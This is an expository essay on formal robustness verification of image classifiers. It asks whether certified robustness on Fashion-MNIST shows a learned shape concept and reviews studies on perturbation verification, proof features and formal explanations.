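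Zhang and Sun (2024) estimated this kind of limit for real datasets in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, which is above zero when some images could belong to more than one class. They put it at about 3% for Fashion-MNIST, but estimated that at ε = 0.1 even the best classifier would fail to be both correct and robust on about 25% of images. They trained a network with a leading certified-training method, and it reached a certified accuracy of 73.78%, just under the resulting ceiling of 75%.

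If the estimate is right, roughly a quarter of images would fail certification even for a network that had learned every shape as well as the images allow. This ceiling applies to all classes together, so it does not show which classes lose most. No single class has a ceiling, since a network can certify every boot by labeling every image a boot.

The estimate is rough, because Zhang and Sun had to infer how each class is distributed over images with 784 pixels. They also mention the objection that classes in real datasets may be well separated, which would make overlap less of a problem. They reply that photography and compression lose information, and that annotators who relabelled CIFAR-10 disagreed on over a third of the images. Pixel distances between actual shirts and T-shirts would help to show how much those two classes overlap. A test result well above 75% would also show that the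 ceiling is too low.

### Similar classes and arbitrary groups

Several researchers have linked low robustness to similarity between classes. In *Adaptive Verifiable Training Using Pairwise Class Similarity*, Wang, Eykholt and colleagues (2020) attribute much of the accuracy lost in certified training to this similarity. One of their CIFAR-10 networks labelled dogs as cats 33.53% of the time but as cars only 7.48%.

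Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, found that they could predict which networks would be fragile from the images alone. They used a standard measure of visual similarity to find the most and least similar pairs of classes in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, then trained small networks to tell each pair apart. In MNIST, the easy pair was 0 and 7, and the hard pair was 7 and 9. Both kinds of network had high test accuracy. When the researchers replaced every weight with +1 or −1, accuracy fell to about chance for the hard pairs but stayed much higher for the easy pairs. Changing weights is different from changing pixels, so this does not show that more images from the easy pairs would be certified robust. But it is a reason to measure the similarity between classes before concluding that a robust network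 has learned better concepts.

A high certified share for a group of classes can also be misread as evidence of a learned concept. Wang and colleagues grouped the Fashion-MNIST classes automatically, using the last-layer weights of an ordinary network. The first split put T-shirt, pullover and coat on one side, and trouser, dress, sandal, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boot on the other. The larger group has no common outline, yet a network with standard certified training provably kept 85.5% of test images on the correct side of the split at ε = 0.1. That is close to the 87% that Flinkow and colleagues reported for clothing and footwear.

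Any image that passes the class property also passes the group property for every group containing its class, so a high certified share for footwear does not show that the network has a concept of footwear. A better test compares footwear with the other 119 ways of choosing three classes out of ten, or with a random selection if verification is slow. If footwear does no better than an arbitrary group such as sandal, coat and bag, the certificates give no reason to think the network treats footwear as a group. If it does better, similar pixel patterns could still be the reason, so the linear and nearest-neighbour controls are worth running on groups too.

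### The same images on twelve networks

If the data alone determined robustness, an image that was fragile for one network would be fragile for all of them. Bosman and colleagues (2025) compared critical ε across 12 ordinarily trained MNIST networks. They used the first 100 training and first 100 test images, and compared each pair of networks only on the images that both classified correctly. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two networks rank the images in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

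| Images | Mean correlation | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Test | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

The data affect an image's rank but do not fully determine it. In a simple model where each image has a fixed difficulty and each network adds its own independent variation, a correlation of 0.39 would mean that difficulty accounts for about 39% of the variation in rank on test images and the individual networks account for the rest.

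Distances between images may not account for all of the shared part. Networks with similar architectures tended to agree more, and the networks may have learned some of the same features, possibly including shape. Bosman and colleagues also do not separate the results by class. Class averages could agree more closely across networks than results for single images do, because averaging would cancel out some of the variation between images.

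Researchers can check this by ranking the classes on several networks with different architectures, alongside the linear and nearest-neighbour classifiers. A lead for boots that appears in all of them probably comes largely from the data. A lead that appears in only some of the networks is more interesting, since the data were the same for all of them. The next step is to look for what those networks do differently, starting with how they were trained.

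### Training that favours some classes

Accuracy can differ between classes even when every class has the same number of training images. On the balanced CIFAR-10 dataset, Benz and colleagues found that the worst class was about 9 points below average accuracy after ordinary training and about 30 points below after adversarial training. Under attack, the worst class was also more than 30 points below average.

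The pattern of strong and weak classes was similar across architectures. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when the class accuracies of two networks deviate from their averages in the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, every pair of architectures scored above 0.93, but the two tested on MNIST scored 0.64. The researchers conclude that the gaps between classes come mainly from the data, and suggest that a class is weaker when another class has very similar features.

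In one experiment, they trained one network on images altered to contain mainly robust features, and another on images containing mainly non-robust features, which Ilyas and colleagues found to be useful but easy to reverse. Both networks were more accurate on some classes than on others. These gaps are in accuracy rather than in certificates, but they show that a network can do much better on some classes while relying mostly on features that people do not see as shape.

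Gaps between classes can also shrink without much learning. Benz and colleagues tried a form of adversarial training that repeatedly raised the weight of classes below average and lowered the weight of the rest. Under attack, the worst class went from more than 30 points below average to about 15. But its accuracy rose by only about 7 points, while overall accuracy under attack dropped from 48.8% to 40.2%, so more than half of the narrowing came from the average getting worse.

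Unequal numbers of training images can create a large gap even between classes that are equally easy to learn. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, proved this for linear classifiers on artificial data. In their example, the two classes are mirror images of each other. Each has four strong features and 48 weak ones, and an adversary can reverse the weak ones. One class is about 7.4 times as common as the other. The best ordinary classifier makes almost no errors on either class, but the best robust classifier gets the rarer class wrong half the time. Their formulas also give the robust recall of that classifier:

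| Class | Robust recall, equal numbers | Robust recall, 7.4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rarer class | 69% | 7% |
| More common class | 69% | 99% |

The 92-point gap comes entirely from class imbalance, because the classifier uses the same features with the same relative weights in both columns and only its threshold changes. Fashion-MNIST's classes are equal in size, but a network trained on the full dataset to separate boots from everything else gets nine other items for every boot. In that case, researchers should balance the two classes before comparing their robust recall.

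The radius used in training can have an even larger effect. Wang and colleagues trained two Fashion-MNIST networks with the same method but different values of ε, then checked how many images provably stayed on the correct side of the automatic split at ε = 0.3:

| ε in training | Test accuracy | Provably on the correct side at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.6% | 0.02% |
| 0.3 | 73.8% | 76.6% |

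The network with almost no certificates at this radius is the more accurate of the two. Part of the difference in certificates may come from the interval bounds used for checking, which can be very loose at radii larger than those used in training. But the training goal clearly matters a great deal. Casadio and colleagues also obtained far more certificates when they trained with a penalty that did not refer to any class. Training for large radii can also cause excessive invariance, where the network keeps the same label even after the object has changed.

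Wang and colleagues then varied the radius ε within a single network, requiring a large radius between dissimilar groups of classes and a small one between similar classes. A difference in robustness between classes in such a network may just reflect these training settings. To interpret the difference, a reader needs to know which radius the training used for each pair of classes, how it weighted their errors and how many images of each class it included. The best control is to train another network with the same settings for every class and see whether the difference remains.

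### Networks built to certify one class

Some architectures make one class easier to certify by design. The networks in the paper behind the AIhub article calculate a convex score, whose graph never dips below any of its tangent planes. If the score is positive, the network assigns the image to the protected class. The tangent plane at that image stays positive up to a certain distance, so the score also stays positive, and the label holds, at least that far. For an image with a negative score, the tangent plane gives no upper limit on how fast the score could rise, so this method cannot certify the other class.

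The researchers used such a network to separate Fashion-MNIST shirts from T-shirts, with 83.1% accuracy after balancing the classes. If shirts were the protected class, a report might list hundreds of certified shirts and no certified T-shirts, but this would not show which shape the network had learned better. A fair comparison would require using a general verifier on both classes or training a second network with T-shirts as the protected class.

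The paper also proves that these networks can separate classes that have no shape. If someone splits random noise images into two classes, some network of this kind separates them perfectly, as long as there are no more images than pixels. With 784 pixels, that allows 392 images in each class. Every image in the protected class then gets a certificate with a radius above zero, even though the images share nothing but their label. The theorem does not give the size of the radii or show whether ordinary training would find such a network.

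This suggests a control for any architecture, which is to shuffle the labels of the Fashion-MNIST training images, retrain the network and verify the images it was trained on. If many of the images randomly labelled "boot" pass at the ε of the original test, memorising individual images is enough to pass at that radius. Certificates for training images would then not be evidence of a learned shape, but certificates for test images still would be, because a network trained on shuffled labels would label only about one in ten new images correctly, by chance.

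## Choosing perturbations that test shape

A small ε-ball allows little change to an outline in Fashion-MNIST, where items appear in grey on a black background. Suppose a boot's pixels are all brighter than 2ε and the background is exactly 0. After any perturbation in the ball, the boot's pixels are still brighter than ε and the background's are not, so thresholding the image at ε recovers the same silhouette. At ε = 0.1, this applies to every item whose pixels are all brighter than 0.2. The outline can change only where an item is very dark, as with the thin strap of a black sandal.

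A classifier that relies on texture can also be robust within the ε-ball. Suppose it measures the average difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels and labels an image "pullover" when that average is above 0.2. A perturbation changes each pixel by at most ε, so it changes the average by at most 2ε. A knitted pullover with an average of 0.5 therefore keeps its label for every ε below 0.15, but the classifier would also label a knitted boot "pullover".

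A claim that a classifier has learned shape therefore needs two tests. The label should stay the same when only features other than shape change, and it should change when only the shape changes. A classifier that always answers "boot" passes the first test but fails the second.

### Moving all the pixels together

For the first test, a verifier has to handle changes much larger than 0.1 per pixel. This is feasible if the pixels move together. Brightness and contrast need only two numbers:

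x′ᵢ = αxᵢ + β for every pixel i,

where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. Raising β to 0.3 takes the image to the edge of an ε-ball of radius 0.3, but that ball also contains every speckled pattern of the same strength, and few networks are robust to all of those. The usual solution is to put an extra layer in front of the network. The layer takes β as its input and produces the altered image, so the verifier searches a line of images instead of a ball with 784 dimensions.

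The range of β may still be too wide to prove at once, so verifiers split it into pieces. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, predict how wide each piece should be. They observed that proof time grows roughly exponentially with a piece's width δ, so the width proved per minute is proportional to δe^(−kδ) for some constant k, and is largest at δ = 1/k. Their tool, VeeP, estimates k from the pieces it has already tried, and chooses a smaller piece if it predicts that the proof would fail at that width.

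For a fully connected Fashion-MNIST network with 50,000 neurons, the smallest brightness change that altered the label averaged 0.30 across 50 images. VeeP certified practically the whole range below that change in 3.5 minutes per image, compared with 15.5 minutes when the range was repeatedly halved and 27.9 when it was split into equal pieces. A network that passes at 0.30 can't be relying on an average-brightness threshold less than 0.30 from the image's own average. It could still be relying on texture, because adding the same amount to every pixel leaves the differences between neighbouring pixels unchanged.

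### Rotating and shifting the object

Shifting a bright boot by one pixel keeps its shape but turns some black pixels bright, so the shifted image lies far outside any ball that a verifier could realistically certify.

To find a pixel's value in a rotated image, software works out where that point lay in the original and blends the four nearest pixels. As the angle changes, the value follows a curve. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) encloses each curve between two straight lines. In the paper's example, one pixel of a digit falls from 0.98 to 0.44 over five sampled angles between 0 and 45°. The line 1.07 − 0.90φ, with the angle φ in radians, passes under or through all five points. Between those points the line may rise above the curve, but the paper's tool, DeepG, proves that it does so by at most 0.10. Lowering the line by that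 amount gives 0.97 − 0.90φ, a lower bound at every angle in the range. DeepG finds an upper line in the same way and passes both to an ordinary verifier.

Their most useful experiment for the shape question compares ways of training the same MNIST network. They tested each version against shifts of up to two pixels in each direction:

| Training | Test accuracy | Fooled by random shifts | Certified |
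|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| Adversarial, pixel changes | 98.9% | 45.5% | 20.2% |
| Certified, pixel changes | 98.4% | 51.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary, with shifted digits | 99.0% | 4.0% | 46.5% |
| Adversarial, with shifted digits | 99.1% | 1.0% | 77.0% |

Training for robustness to pixel changes barely helped when digits were shifted by a pixel or two. The two networks trained that way still changed their answer on about half of the shifted digits. They may have learned shapes tied to fixed positions, a kind of template, but they had not learned shape in the usual sense. This is direct evidence against taking a high certified share in ε-balls as a sign that the network recognises shape.

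For Fashion-MNIST, Balunović and colleagues certified a small convolutional network against three sets of changes:

| Change | Certified | Fooled by random attack |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling by up to 20% | 70.8% | 11.2% |
| Rotation by up to 10°, with slight brightness and contrast changes | 71.4% | 3.6% |
| Scaling by up to 3%, rotation by up to 3°, shear of up to 2% | 56.6% | 3.5% |

The gap between the columns is large. In the last row, the true robust share could be anywhere from 56.6% to 96.5%. Each network had been trained on the change it would face, along with pixel attacks, so the results show what training can achieve, but not that a network becomes robust by learning what clothes look like.

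### Changing the viewpoint

When a camera turns or moves, nearer parts of the scene grow more than distant ones, which a rotation or stretch of the flat image cannot reproduce. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extend the straight-line approach to this case. A homography is the mapping between two views of a flat surface. It gives a pixel's position in the original image as

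u₀ = h₁/h₃ and v₀ = h₂/h₃,

where h₁, h₂ and h₃ depend on the pixel and the camera's movement, and dividing by h₃ accounts for depth. They bound each pixel's value with up to two lines on each side, then run a complete verifier.

They took networks from the verification competition and 100 test images from each dataset. The figures are the percentages of images with a correct label that provably survived the change:

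| Camera turn of up to 5° | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Pitch (turning up or down) | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Roll is an ordinary rotation of the image, which training often includes, and that may be why the first two datasets do better on it. The verifier timed out on 178 traffic-sign checks, so some signs may be more robust than the zeros suggest. For MNIST, the share certified against yaw fell from 76% at 1° to zero at 10°. A classifier for telling pilots whether a runway is visible also did badly, with 1% of images certified for 1° turns.

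When the camera turns about its own centre without moving, the same formula holds for solid objects as for flat ones, so all three turns in the table would be fair tests for boots. Moving the camera sideways would reveal a different part of the boot and would need a three-dimensional model. A turn also brings in scenery that the original photograph does not contain, which software has to fill in. On CIFAR-10, filling the gap with mirrored image content instead of black raised the certified share for a yaw of up to 2.5° from 34% to 42%. Fashion-MNIST avoids this problem because its backgrounds are already black, which makes black the natural choice.

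### Blur and learned variations

Blurring weakens texture but leaves the broad outline, so it is another way to separate the two. Duong, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, verify changes in which each new pixel is a weighted mixture of the old ones. If P∗x is the fully blurred image, the intermediate images are

x(z) = x + z(P∗x − x), with z from 0 to 1.

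Since P∗x is fixed once someone has chosen the image and the blur, this is a single linear layer with one input. Their tool, VeriS, puts that layer in front of the network. They ran it with motion blur on three image classifiers from the competition:

| Largest z | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 523 | 17 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 374 | 145 | 21 |
| 1.0 | 202 | 294 | 44 |

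They also tried giving each pixel its own range, wide enough to cover the blur. That method proved none of the 1,620 properties, because the ranges included many images that no blur could produce. Warping, which moves parts of the input by different amounts, would test shape more directly, but they tested it only on audio and heart recordings.

A network that passes two tests separately may fail when the perturbations are combined. In *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, Duong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found counterexamples for 5% of their properties on an MNIST network with pixel noise of up to 0.04, and for 75% when they combined noise with a flexible family of blurs. Part of the increase may come from changes in brightness, because the weights in these blurs need not add up to one. For boots, a few combinations are still worth verifying, such as a slight rotation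 with a slight blur.

Some changes that keep the shape have no convenient formula, such as making the same boot in suede. A latent-variable model can learn such changes from examples. It describes each picture by a short list of numbers, and changing one number might shear the object or turn it. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, verify ranges of these numbers instead of ranges of pixels. They consider three kinds of range:

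- a segment between the codes of two pictures, such as the same face with and without glasses;
- an axis, which varies one number that the model has learned to link to a named change;
- a region, which varies all the numbers slightly.

On networks for Fashion-MNIST and traffic signs, many images provably kept their label over almost the entire range of the axes that the model had linked to a named change. The range was much smaller for the other axes, but some of those turned the object into something else, so a new label may have been correct. For regions, verification succeeded only for a radius of 0.01, and for fewer than 10% of the images.

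To save time, the model is attached partway through the network and only the later layers are verified. The early layers therefore help define the test. If they discard part of a boot's outline, no axis can vary that part, and a certificate will not cover it. Also, nobody can prove that a learned axis covers every suede boot, or that it covers only suede boots.

The published results for brightness, rotation, viewpoint, motion blur and latent variables all combine the classes. Running the same tools separately on boots and shirts would require enough images of each, but no new method.

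### When the label ought to change

The second test checks for the opposite failure, excessive invariance, in which a network gives the same answer even though the object has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, demonstrated it with a network that can be run in reverse. The network outputs the class logits and a second set of values that play no part in the decision. They combined the logits from one image with the second set of values from another and ran the network in reverse, which produced a picture that looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first. On both MNIST and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they could change what almost any picture showed without changing the logits.

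Those pictures lay far from the originals. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for the same failure inside ε-balls. Their automated method took an MNIST digit, searched for a similar-looking digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and changed the original to resemble it as closely as ε allowed. They also made some images by hand. They had people label the resulting images and treated those labels as correct.

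One network had certificates for 87% of the MNIST test set at ε = 0.4. On images altered within that radius, its labels matched the human labels 60% of the time when the alterations were automated and 12% of the time when they were made by hand. The certificates were valid, because the network kept the same label for every image within the radius. But some of those images showed other digits, so the certificates guaranteed that the network would misclassify them.

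At ε = 0.4, a perturbation can add a clearly visible grey stroke to a black background, which is enough to close a 3 into an 8. At ε = 0.5, every image can become the same uniform grey, since no pixel value is more than 0.5 from the middle of the scale. No network could then be certified robust on images from two different classes. At ε = 0.1, a perturbation is much less likely to turn a boot into something else, but anyone who reports an impressive result at 0.3 should first try to do so within that limit.

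A ball that contains images of another class also distorts the results for networks that respond correctly, because the verifier reports a violation when they switch labels on those images. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, counted how often this happens. They ran α,β-CROWN on three MNIST networks at radii of 0.03 and 0.05, and on three CIFAR-10 networks at 0.03. In place of a human expert, they used a panel of other classifiers, nine for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10. They treated the network's label for a counterexample as reasonable, and the violation as a false positive, if about 30% of the panel gave the same label.

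By this measure, 190 of the 3,320 MNIST violations (5.7%) and 75 of the 2,231 CIFAR-10 violations (3.4%) were false positives. The paper's headline figures of 6.9% and 1.95% match only the first network for each dataset. For those two networks, the researchers also checked the images by eye at radius 0.03. The panel had missed many reasonable labels, and the corrected counts give 79 of 695 for MNIST, or 11.4%, and 35 of 615 for CIFAR-10, or 5.7%. (The paper prints 12.86% for MNIST, but also gives the share of genuine violations as 88.63%, which fits only the lower figure.)

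They then let the first MNIST network use any label that the panel considered reasonable for the original image. False positives fell to 22 of 682 violations, but the number of verified images rose only from 294 to 307 out of 993. In most cases, the verifier found a worse mistake elsewhere in the ball. Ambiguous images therefore explain little of this network's fragility. They could matter more for shirts, which overlap with T-shirts and coats, so anyone comparing shirts with boots should check a few dozen counterexamples from each class by eye.

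### What the shape-versus-texture experiments add

Research on larger photographs has tested shape without verifiers. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019) used pictures with conflicting shape and texture cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. The study counted only answers that matched one of the two cues. People chose the shape in 95.9% of those answers, and ResNet-50, a standard image network, did so in 22.1%. After training on images with randomised textures, the same architecture chose the shape 81% of the time.

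A shape score that counts only shape and texture choices can mislead. If a network picks the shape for 10 pictures, the texture for 5 and something unrelated for 85, its shape score is 10/15, or 67%, even though it picked the shape for only 10% of the pictures. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, avoided forcing a choice between shape and texture by weakening shape, texture or colour one at a time and measuring how much performance dropped. They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the form of small parts, and that newer architectures and training methods reduce this reliance. Medical-imaging models depended more on colour, and satellite-imaging models more on texture.

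The two results contradict each other less than their titles suggest. A network that recognises a cat by the edge of an ear may fail when elephant skin covers the picture with new edges, and so score badly on images with conflicting cues even if it relies little on texture. Under Kim and colleagues' definition of shape, which includes distinctive local parts, that network would still be using shape. For boots, it helps to decide in advance whether recognising a heel is enough or whether the network has to respond to the whole outline. I would require the whole outline, since a claim to have learned "the shape of a boot" suggests it.

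### A test set for "ankle boot"

Four sets of altered images, made from the same hundred or so test boots, cover both halves of the claim:

1. **Silhouettes.** Fill the boot's outline with one shade of grey, chosen so that the average brightness of the whole image stays the same. The label should hold.
2. **Texture swaps.** Fill the outline with a patch of surface from a bag or pullover, repeated as needed and adjusted to the same average brightness. The label should hold.
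3. **Shuffled patches.** Cut the image into four 14-by-14 quarters and rearrange them in all 23 other orders, then repeat with random orders of sixteen 7-by-7 patches. Every pixel value survives, but the outline does not, so the label should change.
4. **Morphs towards a bag.** For each pixel, measure the distance to the edge of the boot, counting it as positive inside and negative outside, and do the same for a bag. Average the two maps with weights 1 − t and t. The pixels with a positive result form the new outline. Fill it with the boot's own texture, again keeping the average brightness constant. The label should change at about the same t as it does for people.

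Fading one photograph into the other would not work for the morphs, because the halfway image would show a faint boot on top of a faint bag.

Different ways of recognising boots should produce different patterns of results:

| The network relies on | Silhouette | Texture swap | Shuffled quarters | Morph to bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole outline | boot | boot | changes | changes about when people do |
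| Local parts, such as the heel | boot | boot | often stays boot | changes when the parts disappear |
| Surface texture | unclear | changes | mostly stays boot | stays boot |
| Average brightness | boot | boot | stays boot | stays boot |

The last two columns are necessary because the first two cannot distinguish a network that uses the outline from one that uses average brightness.

A verifier can strengthen the silhouette and texture tests. Let x be the original boot and s its altered version. The images x + z(s − x), with z from 0 to 1, form a line like the one VeriS uses for blur, and all of them have the same outline. A proof that the label holds along the whole line covers every stage between the photograph and the flat grey shape. For the morphs, the verifier can instead reveal stable errors. If people call a morph a bag but the verifier certifies "ankle boot" throughout its ε-ball,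 no change within that ball corrects the network's error.

People should label all four sets, with "none of these" as an option, because some silhouettes will be unrecognisable at 28 by 28 pixels. The network has no such option and must give even a scrambled boot one of the ten labels. If it also labels many shuffled sneakers "ankle boot", that label is probably its default for strange images. Similarly, if it labels nearly all silhouettes of the other nine classes "bag", the reason may just be that it was never trained on flat grey shapes. The value of z at which each label changes is then more informative than the label at the end of the line.

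## Finding which neurons and pixels a certificate depends on

Tests with altered boots use only the network's labels, so they don't reveal which neurons or pixels a certificate depends on. Two networks can have certificates for the same boot for different reasons. One may respond to the shaft around the ankle and the other to the amount of light in the frame. Researchers can look for the reason in two ways, by finding a few neurons that are enough for the proof or by finding a few pixels that are enough to keep the label from changing.

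### Reducing a proof to a few neurons

Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2024), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, start from something that bound propagation produces anyway, which is a range for every neuron over the ε-ball. They call the range of one neuron in the last hidden layer a proof feature. The logits are weighted sums of these neurons' outputs, so the lead of "ankle boot" over a rival class is a weighted sum too:

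lead = c₁h₁ + … + cₙhₙ + b.

Here hᵢ is the output of neuron i, cᵢ is its weight for boot minus its weight for the rival, and b is a constant. A set of proof features is sufficient if the verifier can still prove the label after someone disconnects all the other neurons from the output. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets, so the method ranks the neurons instead. If neuron i ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ, its priority is

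|cᵢ| × max(|lᵢ|, |uᵢ|),

which is the most that removing it could change the verifier's lower bound on the lead. The algorithm, ProFIt, then works by halves. At the start, every neuron is a candidate and none has a guaranteed place.

1. Test whether the guaranteed neurons and the higher-priority half of the candidates are enough for the proof.
2. If they are, discard the other half.
3. If they aren't, guarantee the higher-priority half a place and continue with the other half as the candidates.
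4. Stop when no candidates remain.

The final set is always sufficient to prove the label because the guaranteed neurons and the candidates together are sufficient at every stage. They are sufficient at the start, when they include the whole layer. Step 2 discards neurons only after a successful test, and step 3 discards nothing. For 1,000 neurons, the search takes at most about a dozen tests, and each test changes only the last layer.

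An invented example with four neurons, where the rival is sneaker and b is −0.2, shows what can go wrong:

| Neuron | Weight c | Range | Priority | Least it can add to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.6 to 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| B | −1 | 0.2 to 1.4 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| C | 1 | 0.9 to 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With all four neurons, the lead is at least 0.6, so the proof works. With only A and B, the lower bound on the lead is −0.4, so the proof fails and the algorithm keeps both. Adding C raises the bound to 0.5, so the algorithm discards D and returns A, B and C.

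But A alone would prove the label, with a bound of 1.0, and so would C alone, with 0.7. B only weakens the proof, and the algorithm keeps it because the priority ignores whether a neuron helps or hurts. If A responded to the shaft and C to overall brightness, the same certificate would have one proof based on the shaft and another based on brightness. Once only six neurons remain, there are just 63 combinations, so it is worth testing them all before interpreting any.

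### Four ways of training, and what the proofs depend on

Banerjee and colleagues applied this to MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary, adversarial and certified training, and to networks whose training combined the last two. They used the first 500 test images for each network. The MNIST results at ε = 0.02 were:

| Training | Proof features at the start | Images certified | Features left, on average |
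|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 459 | 1.96 |
| Adversarial | 1,000 | 415 | 6.02 |
| Certified | 100 | 482 | 6.16 |
| Combined | 100 | 480 | 3.46 |

The algorithm cut the adversarially trained network's 1,000 features to about six. A version that ranked neurons at random left 93, so the priority formula helps remove features. At ε = 0.1, an average of 3.29 features remained, but that average covers only the 191 images the verifier could still certify. A preprint with the same title, Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023), reports 5.57 features for the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.02, using a different verifier, DeepZ, and 500 randomly chosen images.

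A short proof does not show that a network has learned a better concept. The ordinary network had the shortest proofs on MNIST but the longest on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.2/255, where its proofs used 11.12 features, compared with 5.30 for the network trained with certified training.

To find out what the remaining neurons respond to, the researchers drew gradient maps, which show how sensitive a neuron's range is to each pixel. They counted pixels on the object as meaningful and pixels in the background as spurious. For the neuron with the highest priority, they describe these patterns:

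- With ordinary training, the maps highlight parts of the object but also several areas of background.
- With adversarial training, they highlight less of the background.
- With certified training, they highlight almost no background, but they also miss meaningful parts of the object.
- With combined training, they highlight the object and leave out most of the background.

The ordinary and certified networks had certificates for nearly the same number of digits, 459 and 482, so counting certificates would not have revealed this difference. The preprint calls combined training the most effective, while the 2024 abstract says more cautiously that it tends to achieve a middle ground. SABR, a newer certified-training method, was an exception to the pattern. Its maps highlighted the object on CIFAR-10 but made no sense to people on MNIST. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the MNIST network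 was over-regularized, meaning that its training put too much weight on robustness.

### How far to trust the maps

The researchers judged the maps by eye on a selection of images and did not measure how much of each map fell on the object. The networks in the main comparison also differed in architecture, though the same pattern appears in an appendix that compares ordinary, certified and combined training on a single architecture. The researchers did not use Fashion-MNIST or report results by class.

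Proof features also depend on the verifier, because a looser verifier computes wider ranges. DeepZ and α-CROWN identified the same most important neuron for at least 97% of the images that both could certify. They identified the same top ten less often, in one case for only 80% of images. Checking with a second verifier is therefore more important for claims about a set of neurons than for claims about the top one.

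To make the maps, the 2024 paper measures how far the midpoint of a neuron's range moves when a pixel is allowed to vary more. If the neuron responds linearly throughout the ball, its range grows equally in both directions and the midpoint does not move. Taken literally, the formula then gives zero for every pixel, however strongly the neuron depends on it. The preprint avoids this problem by averaging the neuron's ordinary gradient over 100 random images from the ball, and a new study should do the same.

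For a question about outlines, the biggest weakness is the rule that background pixels are spurious, because an outline is where object and background meet. A boot differs from a bag partly because the space above its toe is empty, so a network that uses the boot's outline should respond to the background pixels there.

### Holding pixels still: a four-pixel boot

A verified explanation, which some researchers call a formal explanation, is a set of pixels whose exact values guarantee the label even if every other pixel changes by up to ε. Computing one requires no assumption about which pixels are meaningful. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) computes such sets for image classifiers and requires that no pixel can be removed from the set without losing the guarantee. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls such a set a minimal sufficient explanation.

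Take a boot drawn with four pixels:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | shaft, 0.8 | empty space, 0.1 |
| Bottom | heel, 0.8 | toe, 0.8 |

A bag would fill all four. Suppose the network's lead for boot over bag is

shaft + 0.5 × heel + 0.5 × toe − 3 × space − 0.3,

which is 1.0 for this picture. Let ε be 0.3. The algorithm starts with every pixel fixed, then frees one at a time and asks the verifier whether the label is still safe:

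| Pixel freed next | Smallest possible lead | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Heel | 0.85 | leave it free |
| Toe | 0.70 | leave it free |
| Shaft | 0.40 | leave it free |
| Empty space | −0.50 | fix it again |

The explanation is the empty space alone. But if the algorithm frees the empty space first, the lead stays at 0.1 or more, so that pixel can remain free. Freeing any other pixel as well would make the lead negative, so the explanation becomes the shaft, heel and toe.

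Both answers are correct and minimal, but they share no pixels. A reader would conclude that the network relies on the background if they saw only the first answer, or on the boot if they saw only the second.

If all four pixels in the example can change, the lead can fall by 5ε, so this boot's critical ε is 0.2. At ε = 0.1, all four can change at once without affecting the label, so the explanation is empty. Wu and colleagues note that this happens whenever an image is robust at the chosen ε. A non-empty explanation for a certified boot therefore needs a larger ε than the certificate has. It shows which pixels matter just outside the certified ball, where the label first becomes vulnerable.

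In their own experiments, background pixels mattered on real digits too. The explanation for a handwritten 2 included dark pixels to the left and in the middle, where bright ones could have turned it into a 0 or a 3. Each pixel in an explanation comes with a counterexample, an altered image that gets a different label, which shows the class that the pixel helps rule out. On traffic signs, the explanations mostly stayed inside the sign. That network was convolutional and the MNIST one was fully connected, so the difference may come from the architecture as well as the images.

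### What the size of an explanation depends on

Each step of the algorithm is an ordinary robustness query in which some pixels are held fixed. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) show in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* that one query per input is enough, and that any complete verifier that can hold chosen inputs fixed will work. A Fashion-MNIST image therefore takes at most 784 queries. If a query times out, the pixel being tested stays fixed. The resulting set of fixed pixels still guarantees the label, but it may include unnecessary ones.

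The size of an explanation therefore depends on the order of the pixels and on the verifier, as well as on the network. Wu and colleagues compared both on MNIST at ε = 0.05, and found these average sizes for the same network:

| Order in which pixels are freed | Complete verifier | Incomplete verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Least sensitive first | 180.6 pixels | 330.8 pixels |
| Random | 294.2 pixels | 467.4 pixels |

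The explanations cover anywhere from 23% to 60% of the image for the same network. A difference between boots and shirts could therefore just be due to looser bounds, as with certified shares.

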